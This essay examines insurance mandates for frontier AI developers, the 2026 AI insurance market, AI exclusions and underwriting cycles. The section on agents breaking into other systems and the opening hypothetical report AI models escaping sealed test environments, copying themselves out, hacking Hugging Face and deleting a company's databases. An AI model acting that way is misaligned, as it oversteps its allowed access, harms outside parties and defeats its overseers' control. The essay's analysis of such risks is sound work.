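# Insurance as a condition for deploying advanced AI, and what soft insurance markets do to underwriting

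## How an insurance requirement could make AI deployment safer

Liability insurance pays the compensation that a person or company owes for harming others. Almost every government makes drivers carry it. Some legal scholars want a similar rule for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under such a rule, a developer could release a model only if an insurer had agreed to cover the harm the model might do. An insurer that may have to pay for an accident has reason to estimate how likely the accident is, charge accordingly, and refuse coverage if the risk is too high. The main doubt is that when insurers compete hard for customers, they have tended to cut prices and ask less of the people they insure.

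The law can require insurance, but so can lenders and customers. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) points out that most American states forbid driving without a minimum amount of liability cover, and that mortgage lenders will not finance a house without homeowner's insurance. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), AI developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large companies. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how much force lenders' demands can have. Insurers limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5bn. Major construction projects and commercial aviation then stalled, because bank loans often required the cover, until the government stepped in with subsidised insurance.

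A legal rule would still do something that a contract is unlikely to do. A business customer asks for cover against losses that the customer itself might suffer, and a bank wants its loan repaid. Neither has much reason to insist on cover for strangers. Trout gives the example of a model that is still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims there have no contract with the developer. (They would also fall outside a rule that applied only from the day of release, so the point at which the requirement starts matters.)

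### What a liability policy contains

The policyholder pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to pay what the policyholder owes to third parties. In most policies the insurer also pays for the legal defence and controls it. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what terms.

A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay. There is normally one limit for each claim and a higher one for the whole policy period. Trout describes a technology company with a limit of $5m per claim that suffers a data breach affecting 100,000 customers, 50 of whom sue. The insurer pays at most $5m, because all 50 lawsuits arise from a single error and so count as one claim. Trout puts a typical premium at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance, and at 0.3% to 3% for technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers faulty products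 and services. Many policies also have a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays.

Insurance policies have exclusions, which are specific kinds of loss they don't cover. Trout thinks it is "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer can therefore hold several policies and still have no cover for a catastrophe, so a rule that only required developers to "be insured" would change very little.

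An occurrence policy covers harm from incidents during the policy period, even if the victim sues decades later, while a claims-made policy covers only claims made while the policy, or an agreed extension of it, is in force. If the requirement accepted claims-made cover and ended when a developer withdrew its model, the developer could let the policy lapse, leaving victims who sued later with no insurer to pay them.

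### Four ways cover can constrain a developer

The bluntest way an insurer can make deployment safer is to refuse cover. Where the law requires insurance, a developer that every insurer refuses cannot legally release its system. But the developer needs only one insurer to agree, so the requirement is only as strict as the most lenient insurer whose policies the law accepts.

An insurer can also cover a more dangerous release and charge more for it. The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) give the best-known account of how this works in *Outsourcing Regulation*. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they compare a premium that varies with risk to a tax on harm. A government agency has to decide whether to impose a safety measure on everyone, whereas an insurer only has to work out how much the measure reduces expected losses and offer that much off the premium. Each customer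 can then decide whether the measure is worth buying. For example, car insurers often take 20% off the premium for owners who fit Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars.

This depends on the insurer knowing what a precaution is worth, and it may not know that for a new AI model. Trout argues that crude pricing would still help, because a premium based on company size, economic sector and scale of deployment rises as a developer deploys more widely, which discourages reckless expansion. That seems right, but such a premium gives a developer no reason to make the model itself safer at a given scale.

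The policy can also contain safety duties, with the insurer entitled to refuse a claim if the developer has broken them. Enforcing these duties can cost insurers little, because they often trust customers' answers when selling a policy and investigate only the few who later claim, cancelling the cover if a customer misstated something important. But a refused claim leaves the victim without the insurer's money, and lawmakers usually make insurance compulsory for the victim's sake. Parsons, in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* (2003), describes this problem in Britain, where the rules on employers' liability insurance forbid deductibles and restrict the conditions that insurers can rely on, and insurers may have to pay even when the employer was reckless. The insurer can arrange to pay the injured worker and reclaim money from the employer, which is a sensible compromise as long as the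 employer still has money. Anyone drafting compulsory AI cover would face the same conflict between paying victims reliably and keeping the developer careful.

Inspection gives an insurer better evidence than the developer's word. Pollution insurers send engineers to look at how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Trout notes that insurers can do this to a live AI system quite cheaply, whereas the first insurers of nuclear power stations had no comparable way of getting data. Some evidence suggests that monitoring also changes behaviour. Trout cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer when monitored.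 They had volunteered, however, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to a company that has no choice about being monitored.

### What insurance does to the incentive to take care

The oldest objection to liability insurance is that it makes people careless. Economists call this moral hazard. Someone who does not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it, and the effect can be larger when the insurer covers more of the loss. Parsons recounts that French insurers began to cover liability for driving accidents in the 1820s and had to fight repeated attempts to suppress the policies until a senior court declared them valid in 1845.

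Parsons also reports the usual reply that accidents cost a company far more than its insurer pays. The British Health and Safety Executive estimated in 1994 that a firm paying £1m a year for employers' liability insurance bore true accident costs of between £8m and £36m. This is more reassuring for factories, where an accident injures the firm's own staff and interrupts its own work, than for an AI accident whose victims are mostly people outside the company.

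Insurance can reduce the problem of judgment-proof companies, which have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Such a company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. In an extreme case that Parsons describes, American waste companies owned little besides a landfill site, took in waste for years and dissolved themselves before anyone found the leaks. A judgment-proof company doesn't want to buy insurance against debts it will never pay, which is the standard argument for making cover compulsory. If the premium tracks risk, compulsory cover makes the company pay for the danger in instalments while it still has money.

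This describes AI developers less well than one might expect. Trout asked which of them could survive a liability of about $20bn, roughly the most cover he thinks any company can buy on the commercial market. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI's survival depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. His figures date from 2025, and the largest start-ups have grown a great deal since. He concluded, contrary to his earlier work, that judgment-proofness was not the main thing distorting the industry's incentives.

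Another problem is that liability insurance covers what a company legally owes, which can differ from the harm it causes. A company can reduce what it owes by preventing accidents or by making its negligence harder to prove, and the insurer saves money either way. Trout writes that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings about an attack with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company then learns less from the attack and is more likely to suffer another. The premium also leaves out any harm for which no court would award damages.

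Trout's remedy is to make incidents harder to hide and to hold companies liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault, so that they have little to gain from burying evidence of it. His historical example is American workers' compensation, which in the 1910s clearly made employers responsible for workplace injuries. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and he gives much of the credit to insurers' inspectors and safety engineers. The timing fits, but industry also changed over those two decades, so the decline alone doesn't show how much insurers contributed.

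### The debate over regulation by insurance

Regulation by insurance is the claim that insurers can reduce harm on balance, even after accounting for moral hazard. Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers often do, and sometimes do it better than government, because insurers have better information and lose money when they get things wrong. In the Cato Institute article, Ben-Shahar and Logue give two reasons why insurers would try to reduce harm. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers. And once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for any accident the customer avoids.

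Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out the case against in 2022. According to Trout, they argue partly that competition discourages insurers from spending money to make their customers safer. Safer customers are cheaper to insure, so a rival that spent nothing can win them with a lower price and profit from the first insurer's spending. They also object to counting deductibles as a form of regulation. A company that bears the first $1m of a loss is careful about that $1m because it is uninsured for it, so insurance can hardly be credited with that care.

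The underlying disagreement is about what to compare insured companies with. An insurer that inspects its customers will probably have safer customers than one that does not. But sceptics say that inspection only repairs damage that insurance itself did, and that the comparison should be with a company that has no insurance and bears its own losses.

Trout accepts that comparison and builds a two-step test on it. The first step is to identify what, if anything, already distorts a company's incentives before it buys insurance. If nothing does, insurance can only make matters worse. The second is to judge whether insurers are likely to correct the distortion, given the kind of customer, risk and insurer involved and the structure of the insurance market. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that stands to gain if more developers have to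 buy cover. He says that he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it.

He thinks frontier AI does well on the first step. Developers are racing for market share. Each pays the full cost of its own safety research while its competitors share the benefit, and each would suffer from a public backlash against an accident at any of them. He adds that start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and that the developer moving fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. He sees much less for insurers to do about ordinary product faults, since customers already punish unreliable products. He expects insurers to help most with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders.

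The support for these claims is uneven. For instance, he cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority, but this measures their opinions, not how much any developer underspends. He also concedes that few studies are powerful enough to show whether insurance reduces losses much among overconfident policyholders, a group he thinks includes AI founders.

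On the second step, he is closer to the sceptics than his view of the first step suggests. He expects that insurers, left alone, would exclude AI catastrophes or charge exorbitant prices to cover them, and he thinks the government would have to design a mandate carefully to get anything better. Both sides also agree that specialised insurers, which know one industry well, can be good at reducing losses. They disagree mainly about whether ordinary insurers, competing with one another, will do the same.

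### A worked example

Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $100bn of harm, and spending $150m on safety would halve that chance. The spending would reduce expected harm from $1bn to $500m, so it is worthwhile for society. But the developer can lose only its $10bn in assets. Without insurance, its own expected loss is 1% of $10bn, or $100m, and the safety spending would reduce this to $50m. The developer does not spend the money because it would be paying $150m to save $50m.

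Now suppose the law requires $30bn of cover, priced at exactly the expected payout. The premium is $300m without the safety work and $150m with it. The developer's own $10bn is still at risk, because the harm is far larger than the cover.

| Arrangement | Saved on premium | Saved on own expected loss | Total saved | Spends $150m on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | none | $50m | $50m | No |
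| $30bn of cover, premium follows risk | $150m | $50m | $200m | Yes |
| $30bn of cover, flat premium | $0 | $50m | $50m | No |

Insurance with a flat premium would give victims $30bn more to draw on after a disaster, but it would not change how likely the disaster is. It can also remove the developer's financial incentive to prevent harm, a problem known as moral hazard. If the harm were $20bn instead of $100bn, the insurance would cover all of it, so safety spending would save the developer nothing, compared with $50m if it had no insurance.

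The example assumes a good deal:

- The developer cares only about expected cost, and courts make it liable for the whole harm.
- The insurer knows the odds and can see the safety spending. In fact it does not need perfect sight: the developer spends so long as the premium falls by more than $100m of the $150m that it should.
- The premium contains nothing for the insurer's expenses, profit or cost of capital.
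- Paying for safety or insurance does not eat into the $10bn. If it did, each dollar spent on safety would be a dollar that victims could not collect, which makes care slightly cheaper for the developer. At odds of 1% this hardly matters.
- Someone is able to sell $30bn of cover.

The last of these is the most doubtful. If Trout's rough ceiling of $20bn is right, the developer would save $100m on its premium and $50m on its own expected loss. Together these equal the cost of the safety work, so the developer might or might not do it. A developer with more than $100bn of assets would save $500m, and would pay for the work even without an insurance requirement. This fits Trout's view that thin assets are not the central problem at the largest companies, but the calculation leaves out the race and the overconfidence, which he thinks are the central problems.

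The example also assumes that the premium stays at the right level, which it often does not in real insurance markets. A soft market is a period when cover is plentiful, prices fall and terms loosen. A hard market is a period when cover is scarce, prices rise and terms tighten. Trout suggests that pressure to underprice in a soft market may weaken insurers' interest in preventing losses, while a hard market may give them the money and leverage to demand more. But a soft market can undo the requirement's effect on safety even if insurers still inspect developers and rank them correctly. Suppose competition pushes every premium down to half the expected payout. The safety work now takes $75m off the premium instead of $150m, so it saves the developer $125m in total, less than the $150m it costs. The developer skips the work and goes ahead with the release, in full compliance with the law.

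## What insurance AI developers can buy in 2026

No developer could buy the $30bn of cover in the example above. The largest AI policy on public record belongs to OpenAI and pays up to $300m. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, puts the visible limit on cover for frontier developers in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Businesses that only use AI have more choice, and several insurers began competing for them in 2026. Meanwhile, many insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from the ordinary policies these businesses already hold.

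### Taking AI out of ordinary policies

Most business policies do not mention AI, so they neither promise to pay for losses it causes nor exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, gives a similar figure for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Both firms earn money when companies buy separate AI policies, but the basic point is hard to dispute, because insurers set the terms of most business policies without AI in mind. They therefore carry a risk they have mostly not charged for.

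The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that insurers across the United States use. In January 2026 three of its optional clauses took effect. An insurer can add them to a commercial general liability policy, the basic policy that companies buy against injuring people, damaging property or defaming someone. The National Law Review sets out what each one removes:

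| Form | Harm it removes from cover when generative AI causes it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the policy for products and completed work |

An insurer that chooses CG 40 48 would still pay if a chatbot's bad instructions injured somebody, but one that chooses CG 40 47 could refuse. CG 40 47 applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and another article in the National Law Review warns that an insurer could rely on that phrase even if AI was not the only cause of the harm.

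AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions for their policies, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed clause excludes claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover merely because the person suing alleges that AI played a part. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusion but wanted the option for later.

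Insurers' filings show that they want the option to exclude AI, but don't show that they have stopped covering it. CSIS cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. That is only about 48 per state, and a national insurer may file the same clause in dozens of states and for several subsidiaries. AIG's spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts the standard forms automatically.

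CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate policy. Some of the risks have no policy that covers them. This is more worrying than the fact that 90 of the 112 combinations are marked as excluded, because a high number of exclusions doesn't by itself show a gap in coverage. If each risk were covered by exactly one policy, 98 combinations would still be excluded, but a company that bought all eight policies would have no gap.

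### Why insurers fear one model failing

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400m or $500m loss at a single company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses caused by one AI provider's mistake.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1m to an AI error in any year. If the errors are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100m in total, and the total will almost never exceed $130m. Now suppose that all 10,000 companies rely on the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once. The expected cost is still $100m a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10bn in the other. It therefore needs access to $10bn to cover its claims, though it may collect little more than $100m a year in premiums.

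The actual risk lies somewhere between these cases, since companies use different models for different jobs, but nobody has enough claims history to say where. CSIS compares the danger to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty update from a security company disabled computers at businesses around the world. Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy, normally helps by spreading losses across many unrelated risks, so it helps much less if every insurer is trying to pass on the same risk.

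Some insurers cover AI but exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The exclusion makes AI cover much safer to sell, but it also removes the loss that would give an insurer the strongest reason to care how a frontier developer tests its models.

### Policies written for AI

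A few insurers and start-ups sell policies that name AI, which the industry calls affirmative cover. CSIS describes most of the policies below, aicentral describes HSB's, and National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes Cowbell's.

| Seller | Typical buyer | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A company with one defined AI tool | Cover if the tool performs worse than agreed, up to $50m |
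| AIUC | AI companies such as ElevenLabs, which makes voice software | Cover for AI agents, up to $50m |
| Armilla | Companies exposed to AI errors | Cover for poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulation, up to $25m |
| Testudo | Medium and large companies using generative AI | Cover for lawsuits, on claims-made terms |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Small and medium businesses | Cover for injury, property damage and advertising injury |
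| Cowbell | Small and medium American businesses using agents | Cover for agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, from January 2027 |

Most of these buyers use somebody else's model or build a product on one. They need the cover partly because developers limit their own liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. Copyright claims are an important exception, because the main developers promise to protect their customers against them. But if a model's mistake injures someone, the business that deployed it will likely pay most of the bill.

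A company that builds its own models can be easier to insure. The insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. According to CSIS, this is because an underwriter can check how a company built and tested its own model, but neither the underwriter nor the business can inspect a model the business rents.

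Headline limits can overstate how much AI risk a policy covers. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5m cyber policy that would pay only $500,000 towards an AI claim. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems, whose behaviour the policyholder cannot explain. The black-box exclusion could remove all of a developer's cover, since Anthropic says in its share prospectus that developers cannot fully control any given output.

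### How Munich Re insures an AI tool

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. Its underwriting is the easiest to follow, because it turns on a number.

1. The buyer and the insurer define the system and the job it does. One of the tools that Munich Re covers screens mortgage applications.
2. An underwriter has to judge how well the tool works. Munich Re evaluated the mortgage tool itself.
3. The two sides agree on the accuracy or error rate that the tool should achieve.
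4. Someone has to keep measuring the tool once the policy starts. If its performance falls below the agreed level, the policy responds.

Suppose the agreed error rate is 2% and the tool handles 50,000 applications. The buyer has to accept 1,000 mistakes. If the tool makes 1,400, the buyer has a claim, whether or not the programmers were negligent. The insurer also has a good reason to test the tool carefully, since it loses money if it agrees to an error rate that the tool exceeds.

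But the policy covers only the kind of performance failure that its number measures. If the mortgage tool leaked applicants' bank details but still met its accuracy target, the leak would not trigger a payout. Although this product has the clearest test for when to pay, it is one of the hardest to extend to frontier developers, because a frontier model does thousands of different jobs and has no single error rate. The accidents that worry supporters of an insurance requirement, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, are also not lapses in accuracy.

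Insurers that cover a wider range of risks need broader tests. Many run simulations to see how often a system makes errors, which the Wall Street Journal describes as a de facto audit. AIUC has its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. To be certified, a company must let an outside auditor check its safeguards and let testers try to make its agent misbehave. The testing continues after certification. AIUC needs the standard to be credible, but it also needs enough companies to pass so that it has customers to insure.

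Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that prices and sells policies on behalf of insurers. Two insurers at Lloyd's of London back its policies and bear the losses. Managing general agents usually earn commission on what they sell, so a misjudged risk costs them money only indirectly, if the insurers withdraw their backing.

Underwriters also ask for and rely on records of bias tests, evaluation results and model cards, which are developers' summaries of what a model does and how it performed in testing. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, explains how an insurer can use a wrong answer to an underwriter's question to deny a claim. He advises companies to negotiate terms under which a misstatement counts against them only if it was important and they knew it was false, and never cancels the whole policy.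 This is sensible advice for a buyer, but such terms weaken one of the main ways a policy can enforce safety duties. Buyers will find them easier to get when insurers badly want their business.

Insurers may not be able to run useful tests on the most capable models. Red-teaming is cheap only if the developer gives the insurer access to the model. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it is so good at finding software flaws. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases, along with public tests that are now too easy for the best models, leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". An insurance requirement could partly solve this problem by making access a condition of cover.

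### How the largest developers cover themselves

The leading AI companies hold the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance, but beyond those they mostly rely on their own money. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a copyright case, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that its insurance did not fully cover the settlement. In the filing, Anthropic also disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' cover, which protects executives from personal liability, and said it had made promises to compensate others with no upper limit.

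Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public. In the passages that the National Law Review quotes, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and says the company may be unable to get some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

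A company has good legal reasons to put warnings like this in a prospectus, and can easily add one more. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor, who notes that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Still, people who sell the insurance say much the same. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, head of the insurance brokerage at Marsh, said there was too little capacity everywhere but that this was changing. Talk of a shortage brings sellers and brokers customers and investors, so the small limits on the policies they sell are better evidence of one.

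Anthropic's own resources are far larger. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has about $131bn on hand. It would comfortably pass Trout's test of surviving a $20bn liability, at least for now. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800bn on computing, and nobody has set aside the money it holds for victims.

A developer can set money aside through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. CSIS says that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored the idea, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition", because the parent company still bears the loss. The captive may pass part of the risk on to outside insurers. If it doesn't, the developer has an insurance policy but no independent underwriter, so a law that accepted captives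 without further conditions would let developers approve their own releases.

Premiums are also too small for a discount to change how a large AI developer trains or releases its models. At the rates Trout gives as typical for technology errors and omissions insurance, OpenAI's $300m of cover would cost between $0.9m and $9m a year. Cover for a frontier developer may well cost more, but even ten times the top rate would be $90m, about half a percent of the $16.8bn that thezvi gives as Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. An insurer could still influence a developer by refusing cover or insisting on an inspection, but only if the developer needed the policy for some other reason, such as a legal requirement.

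Directors' and officers' cover might have more effect, because it protects the people who make the decisions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that this cover could strengthen a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls. If someone had reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to protect the executives. This would make executives take such reports seriously, but it would also give them a reason to want no reports filed.

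### After AI agents broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Meta disclosed a similar escape in August. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

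CSIS treats exclusion as the insurers' response to the break-in. Its main evidence is that Verisk's Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. But the drafting can't have been a reaction to the news, because Hugging Face didn't disclose the break-in until 16 July and OpenAI didn't acknowledge its part until 21 July. Insurers were already worried about agents, and in October Verisk was still considering the new clauses.

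*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy covers the victim of unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. Insurers have not widely added AI exclusions to cyber policies, and Stewarts expects brokers and customers to resist any attempt to add them. A company whose AI agent gains unauthorised access to another company's systems is less well protected. Its own cyber policy may not cover an attack on somebody else, and its errors and omissions policy will generally require the claimant to allege that the company itself did something wrong.

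The victim's insurer is therefore the one most likely to pay for damage caused by a rogue agent. It has no contract with the developer, so it cannot raise the developer's premium or inspect its tests. It can sue the developer to recover the money, but it would have to prove that the developer was liable.

A company's own agent can also harm it. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the production databases and their backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine points out that cyber policies are usually written for intrusions, but this agent was using valid credentials, so the incident may not have triggered the cover. Cowbell's new policy addresses this by defining an "AI incident" to include agents that exceed their authority or act without the required approval. Cowbell is about to sell this cover to small businesses, while Verisk is considering helping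 other insurers exclude much the same behaviour.

### Scarce for developers, competitive for their customers

Developers face scarce cover and low limits, as buyers do in a hard market. But a hard market normally follows a softer one, and developers have never had plentiful cover for catastrophic AI harm. CSIS describes the problem as structural rather than merely cyclical, which seems right for failures that affect many companies at once. More capital would raise the limits, but 10,000 companies that depend on one model would still be exposed to the same failure.

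The market for business customers is moving the other way. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. In September it added AI to its intellectual property policy, following a similar move by its rival Beazley (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Customers have more choice but not necessarily lower prices, and some of the new cover involves close scrutiny. Beazley's underwriters, for instance, ask structured questions about how a customer governs its use of AI before they will cover it.

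The clearest pressure towards looser terms comes from Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker. In October, Studer wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and warned that Marsh would advise its clients to go elsewhere if an insurer insisted on it. He argued, fairly, that exclusions would create uncertainty and disputes, and he accepted that agents pose new problems that insurers, brokers and clients need to work out together. But Marsh acts for the buyers and is large enough to move a great deal of business, so an insurer that excludes AI, or asks awkward questions about it, could lose customers to one that does neither.

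If the pressure works, ordinary policies will keep covering AI without anyone having examined it. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and found that underwriters collected little data on how their customers used AI, and that many could not tell whether a customer was using it at all.

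## Why competition on price weakens underwriting

An insurer that gives way to a broker such as Marsh collects the premium now and may not find out for years whether it charged enough. Insurers in many lines face the same choice, and the industry calls the resulting swings between soft and hard markets the underwriting cycle. In a soft market, many insurers end up with a combined ratio above 100%, meaning their claims and expenses exceed their premiums. Leader's Edge (2011), an insurance trade magazine, dates the last three hard markets before 2011 to 1975–78, 1984–87 and 2000–03.

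An insurer with a combined ratio above 100% hasn't necessarily charged too little, because it invests the premiums until claims fall due. To pay a $100 claim in five years, it needs $86 today if its investments earn 3% a year, but only $62 if they earn 10%. Premiums should therefore fall when interest rates rise. It is harder to explain why an insurer would charge less than it should expect a policy to cost, even after counting investment income.

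### Capital shocks

One group of theories starts from insurers' capital, the money they hold in case claims exceed premiums. Capital limits how much cover they can safely sell.

1. A disaster or a run of unexpectedly large claims uses up part of the capital.
2. Insurers can't replace it quickly and cheaply. Their managers know more than outside investors do about how bad the old claims are, so investors demand a high return for the risk of an unpleasant surprise.
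3. Insurers sell less cover. Many customers need it anyway, often because a law or a lender requires it, so prices jump.
4. The high prices bring profits, which rebuild the capital and attract new investors.
5. Insurers now have more capital than they need for the business they have. They compete for customers, and prices fall.

The jump in the third step can be sudden. In *Where Is The Insurance Cycle?*, a presentation from the Tobin College of Business, Mildenhall (2018) describes insurers as willing to sell more cover at roughly the same price until they reach capacity, after which they will sell hardly any more at any price.

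The theory explains scarcity better than it explains underpricing. Harrington, Niehaus and Yu (2013) note in *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles* that some economists think soft-market prices return to long-run cost and don't fall below it. If that were all that happened, an insurance requirement would work properly in soft markets and have trouble only in hard ones.

### How prices can fall below cost

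Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, examine two reasons why some insurers might charge too little and push down other insurers' prices. One is the winner's curse, in which insurers disagree about how much a risk will cost and the customer tends to choose the insurer with the lowest estimate.

Suppose a risk has an expected loss of 100, and each insurer's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 130, independently of the others. Each insurer charges its estimate. With n bidders, the lowest bid averages 70 + 60/(n+1), which is 90 with two bidders and 80 with five. The estimates are right on average, but the winning insurer loses money on average because it wins only when its estimate is the lowest.

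An insurer that understands this will bid more than its estimate. If all five bidders added 20, the winning bid would average 100 and the winner would break even. But if one insurer added 20 and the other four added nothing, it would win less than 3% of the business instead of 20%. It would still lose a little money on average, because it would win only when its own estimate was unusually low, and its winning bids would average about 97.

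The same selection affects safety. If five insurers test a model and one misses a dangerous capability, that insurer will probably bid lowest. An insurance requirement would then let the insurer that understood the model least decide whether it can be released.

Harrington and Danzon expect the winner's curse to be worse where new insurers can enter easily, insurers rely on different information, and insurers are slow to learn whether their estimates were right. AI cover fits this description closely. However, Harrington and Danzon's tests on American insurers' accounts supported their other explanation, not this one.

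One explanation is that some insurers have little to lose from going bankrupt. An insurer's shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. Many customers don't check whether their insurer is sound, partly because American states run guaranty funds that pay some of a failed insurer's claims. These funds don't charge risky insurers more than safe ones. Most insurers are careful because bankruptcy would destroy the value of their good reputation and of the customers who renew each year. A new or failing insurer may have little reputation and few renewing customers to lose.

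The release in the earlier worked example had a 1% chance of causing $100bn of harm, and the law required $30bn of cover. Suppose an insurer with only $1bn of capital is allowed to sell the whole policy. The expected payout is $300m, but the insurer can lose only $1bn, so its own expected loss is $10m. It could charge $20m and still expect to make money. Safety work that halved the chance of harm would be worth only $5m to this insurer, so it would have almost no reason to offer a discount for that work. The insurer is judgment-proof, like a developer with few assets, and the requirement has only moved the problem from the developer to the insurer. Rules on insurers' capital exist partly to prevent this, so the effectiveness of a law that makes AI cover compulsory depends on how well regulators enforce those rules.

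Underpricing is hard to spot because insurers collect premiums well before they pay claims. Harrington and Danzon put the average delay at five years or more in product liability and other long-tail lines. In the meantime, the insurer reports its own estimate of what it will owe, and an optimistic estimate makes a badly priced policy look profitable. Outsiders cannot easily tell an insurer that is underpricing from one that charges less because it has found a cheaper way to run its business.

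Underpricing is hard to detect when catastrophes are rare, even if claims arrive without delay. An insurer that covered one release like the example's each year, at half the right price, would have a 90% chance of paying no claims in the first ten years. If it paid none, it would report a profit every year, and a competitor that had refused the business would struggle to defend that decision to its shareholders.

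### Why sound insurers follow

Finding and assessing a new customer costs money, which insurers expect to earn back through renewals. If a reckless rival offers that customer a lower price, a sound insurer may do better to match it than to lose the renewals. Harrington and Danzon argue that matching makes sense as long as the price covers the extra cost of serving that customer, even if the insurer couldn't survive on such prices for long.

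In *Underwriting Cycles and Insurance Solvency*, Shalom Feldblum, an actuary at Liberty Mutual, thinks large insurers deliberately cut prices below even this level to punish aggressive rivals. Some of the weaker insurers fail, which frightens the survivors, and the industry returns to making a profit. If he is right, bankruptcies help end a soft market as well as result from it.

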